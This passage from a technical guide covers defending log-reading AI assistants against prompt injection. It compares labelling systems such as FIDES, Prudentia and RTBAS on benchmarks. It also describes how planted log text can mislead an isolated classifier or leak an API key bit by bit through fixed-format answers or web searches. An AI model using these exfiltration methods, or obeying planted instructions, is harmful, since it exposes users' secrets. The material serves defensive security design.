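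| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With another OpenAI model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The approval counts leave out failed tasks. The researchers observed that in most failures the agent kept repeating calls that broke the policy, and each of those calls would have asked a real user for approval. They also assumed that the user would stop every malicious call, which approval fatigue makes doubtful.

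On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The agent could do the ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, without reading the untrusted text. It is much harder to diagnose an outage without reading the logs.

Other systems are designed to make the labels less restrictive. Shah and Kathrotia describe RTBAS, which uses models to estimate which inputs influenced an output, so a log line that did not affect the answer need not taint it. They report that RTBAS stopped all targeted attacks on AgentDojo with little loss of usefulness. But they warn that a model that assigns labels must read untrusted text, so an attacker can target it too.

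Products in everyday use often decide whether a tool call needs the user's approval based on the type of tool. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user to approve the rest. Its approval request is the same whether or not the session has read anything an outsider wrote.

### Why telemetry closes the gate so quickly

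In the earlier trace, the shop labelled its error log as outside text but not as private, which was lenient because its redaction filter misses one login token in 100. If the shop also labels the log as private, reading a single line moves the session from CLEAN straight to BOTH, and the assistant cannot even open the payment company's status page.

Suppose 900 of the shop's 1,000 monthly questions require a log or an error report. The rule then blocks outbound requests in all 900 sessions. If one session in ten needs something from outside the company, the rule interrupts 90 legitimate investigations a month to stop the two or so attempted leaks calculated earlier. That may be worthwhile for a company with valuable data, but engineers will look for ways around a rule that blocks them three times a day.

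Labelling each field separately helps, because a design like FIDES could then hide only the User-Agent string and keep the context trusted. It does not work for error reports sent to a public Sentry address, because a forger controls most of the record. The developers of each service would also have to maintain the labels. The error message, which is often the most useful field, would usually stay hidden.

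During a long investigation, the assistant's context may fill up, and its software may condense older material into a summary. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if the summary takes the lowest trust label of anything in it, one untrusted line makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, recording the source of each claim, or replacing old results with placeholders. The shop should not drop the label, because the assistant would then treat the attacker's text as its own notes.

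### An isolated model with fixed answers

An assistant can use a log and keep working if an isolated model reads it and returns a value from a short list. The planning model might have the isolated model classify 60 log lines by the cause that fits best: a timeout, a rejected password, a full disk or something else. The planning model receives only the answer, so the attacker cannot use the log lines to give it new instructions. Costa and colleagues include an answer's format in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but reject untrusted free text.

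They did not use fixed formats in their AgentDojo tests because they found them unnecessary for most of the tasks. The results therefore do not show how well an agent can diagnose problems when it is limited to fixed formats.

An attacker can still choose the isolated model's answer. Planted text could make the model report a full disk when the real cause is an attack on the login page, and the engineer would then look in the wrong place.

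An answer chosen from a fixed list can also leak private data. Suppose the 60 log lines include both a planted instruction and an API key that redaction missed. The instruction tells the isolated model to choose among the four causes according to part of the key. If the planning model then opens a public help page for that cause, anyone who can see which page it opened learns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 characters contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits, so the attacker needs 120 answers. At 200 exposures a month, that would take about 18 days if the instruction worked every time.

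Larger formats leak much faster:

| Format of the answer | Possible values | Bits per answer | Answers needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 240 |
| One of four causes | 4 | 2 | 120 |
| Time of day, to the second | 86,400 | 16.4 | 15 |
| Ten-digit number | 10 billion | 33.2 | 8 |

A field that looks harmless, such as an order number, can leak a key over a handful of answers. To do this, the attacker has to plant instructions to include a different part of the key each time, and has to see the resulting requests. The shop can make this much harder by using short lists, opening only pages where outsiders cannot see who visits, and never giving the isolated model secrets and outside text together. The last measure is difficult with logs, because the same file may contain both the secret and the planted text.

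### A second session for web lookups

The shop could also give web access to a second session that has no private data. The main session reads logs and customer records but cannot contact outsiders. To look up an error code, it passes a question to the second session, which searches the web and returns an answer.

The question itself is an outbound message from a session that has read both kinds of data. If the model can write it freely, an attacker who controls the assistant can make it include a customer's address, and the second session will send that address to a website. Meta's rule permits an agent to restart with a fresh context, but this protects the data only if the old session cannot pass arbitrary text to the new one.

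The shop could replace the free-text question with a form. The assistant would choose one of 200 installed software packages and one of 50 error codes, and ordinary software would write the search from those choices. There are 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible searches, so each carries at most 13.3 bits, and stealing the 240-bit key would take 19 of them. If the gate allows three searches per incident, one incident can leak no more than 40 bits, and the attacker learns those bits only by seeing the searches.

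The answer from the web is outside text, so it may contain another injection. The main session is already in BOTH, so the answer does not create a new way to send data out, but it can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

The form fails when the engineer needs to search for an unfamiliar error message. The engineer can then type the search personally, leaving out anything private. Doing all web research before reading the logs would also avoid the problem, but engineers rarely know what to look up until they have seen the error.

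### Releasing one item

Sometimes private data has to leave. The payment company may need an error report to find a fault on its side, and no fixed list can contain that. An engineer can then approve the release of a specific item:

```
WHEN A SESSION IN BOTH WANTS TO SEND DATA OUT
  refuse if the destination is not on the allowlist
  refuse if any part of the data cannot be decoded
  show the engineer the exact text, its sources and the recipient
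  let the engineer delete parts of it
  if the engineer approves:
      send exactly that text, to that recipient, once
  keep the session in BOTH
```

Suppose the assistant prepares a report for the payment company and includes a list of customer addresses because of a planted line. The engineer sees the addresses, deletes them and approves the rest. If the assistant then changes the text or tries to send it again, the gate requires a new approval. The audit record that Shah and Kathrotia propose includes how many times the agent has used each approval, which would reveal an attempt to reuse one.

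This is safer for telemetry than Prudentia's endorsement. An engineer who endorses 60 log lines has to notice the one that an attacker wrote to look like a repair note. If the engineer misses it, the context remains trusted, and the assistant can follow the attacker's instruction with any tool whose policy requires only a trusted context. An engineer who releases an item has the easier task of deciding whether this text should go to this company, and a mistake exposes only that text. Kolluri and colleagues made a similar choice about confidentiality. Prudentia cannot ask a user to declare private data public in general, because whether to release it depends on the situation.

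If the lookup form handles 80 of the shop's 90 monthly interruptions, engineers would have about ten releases to read, compared with the 300 harmless prompts in the earlier example. If an alert starts an investigation at night when nobody is on duty, the gate holds the request until morning.
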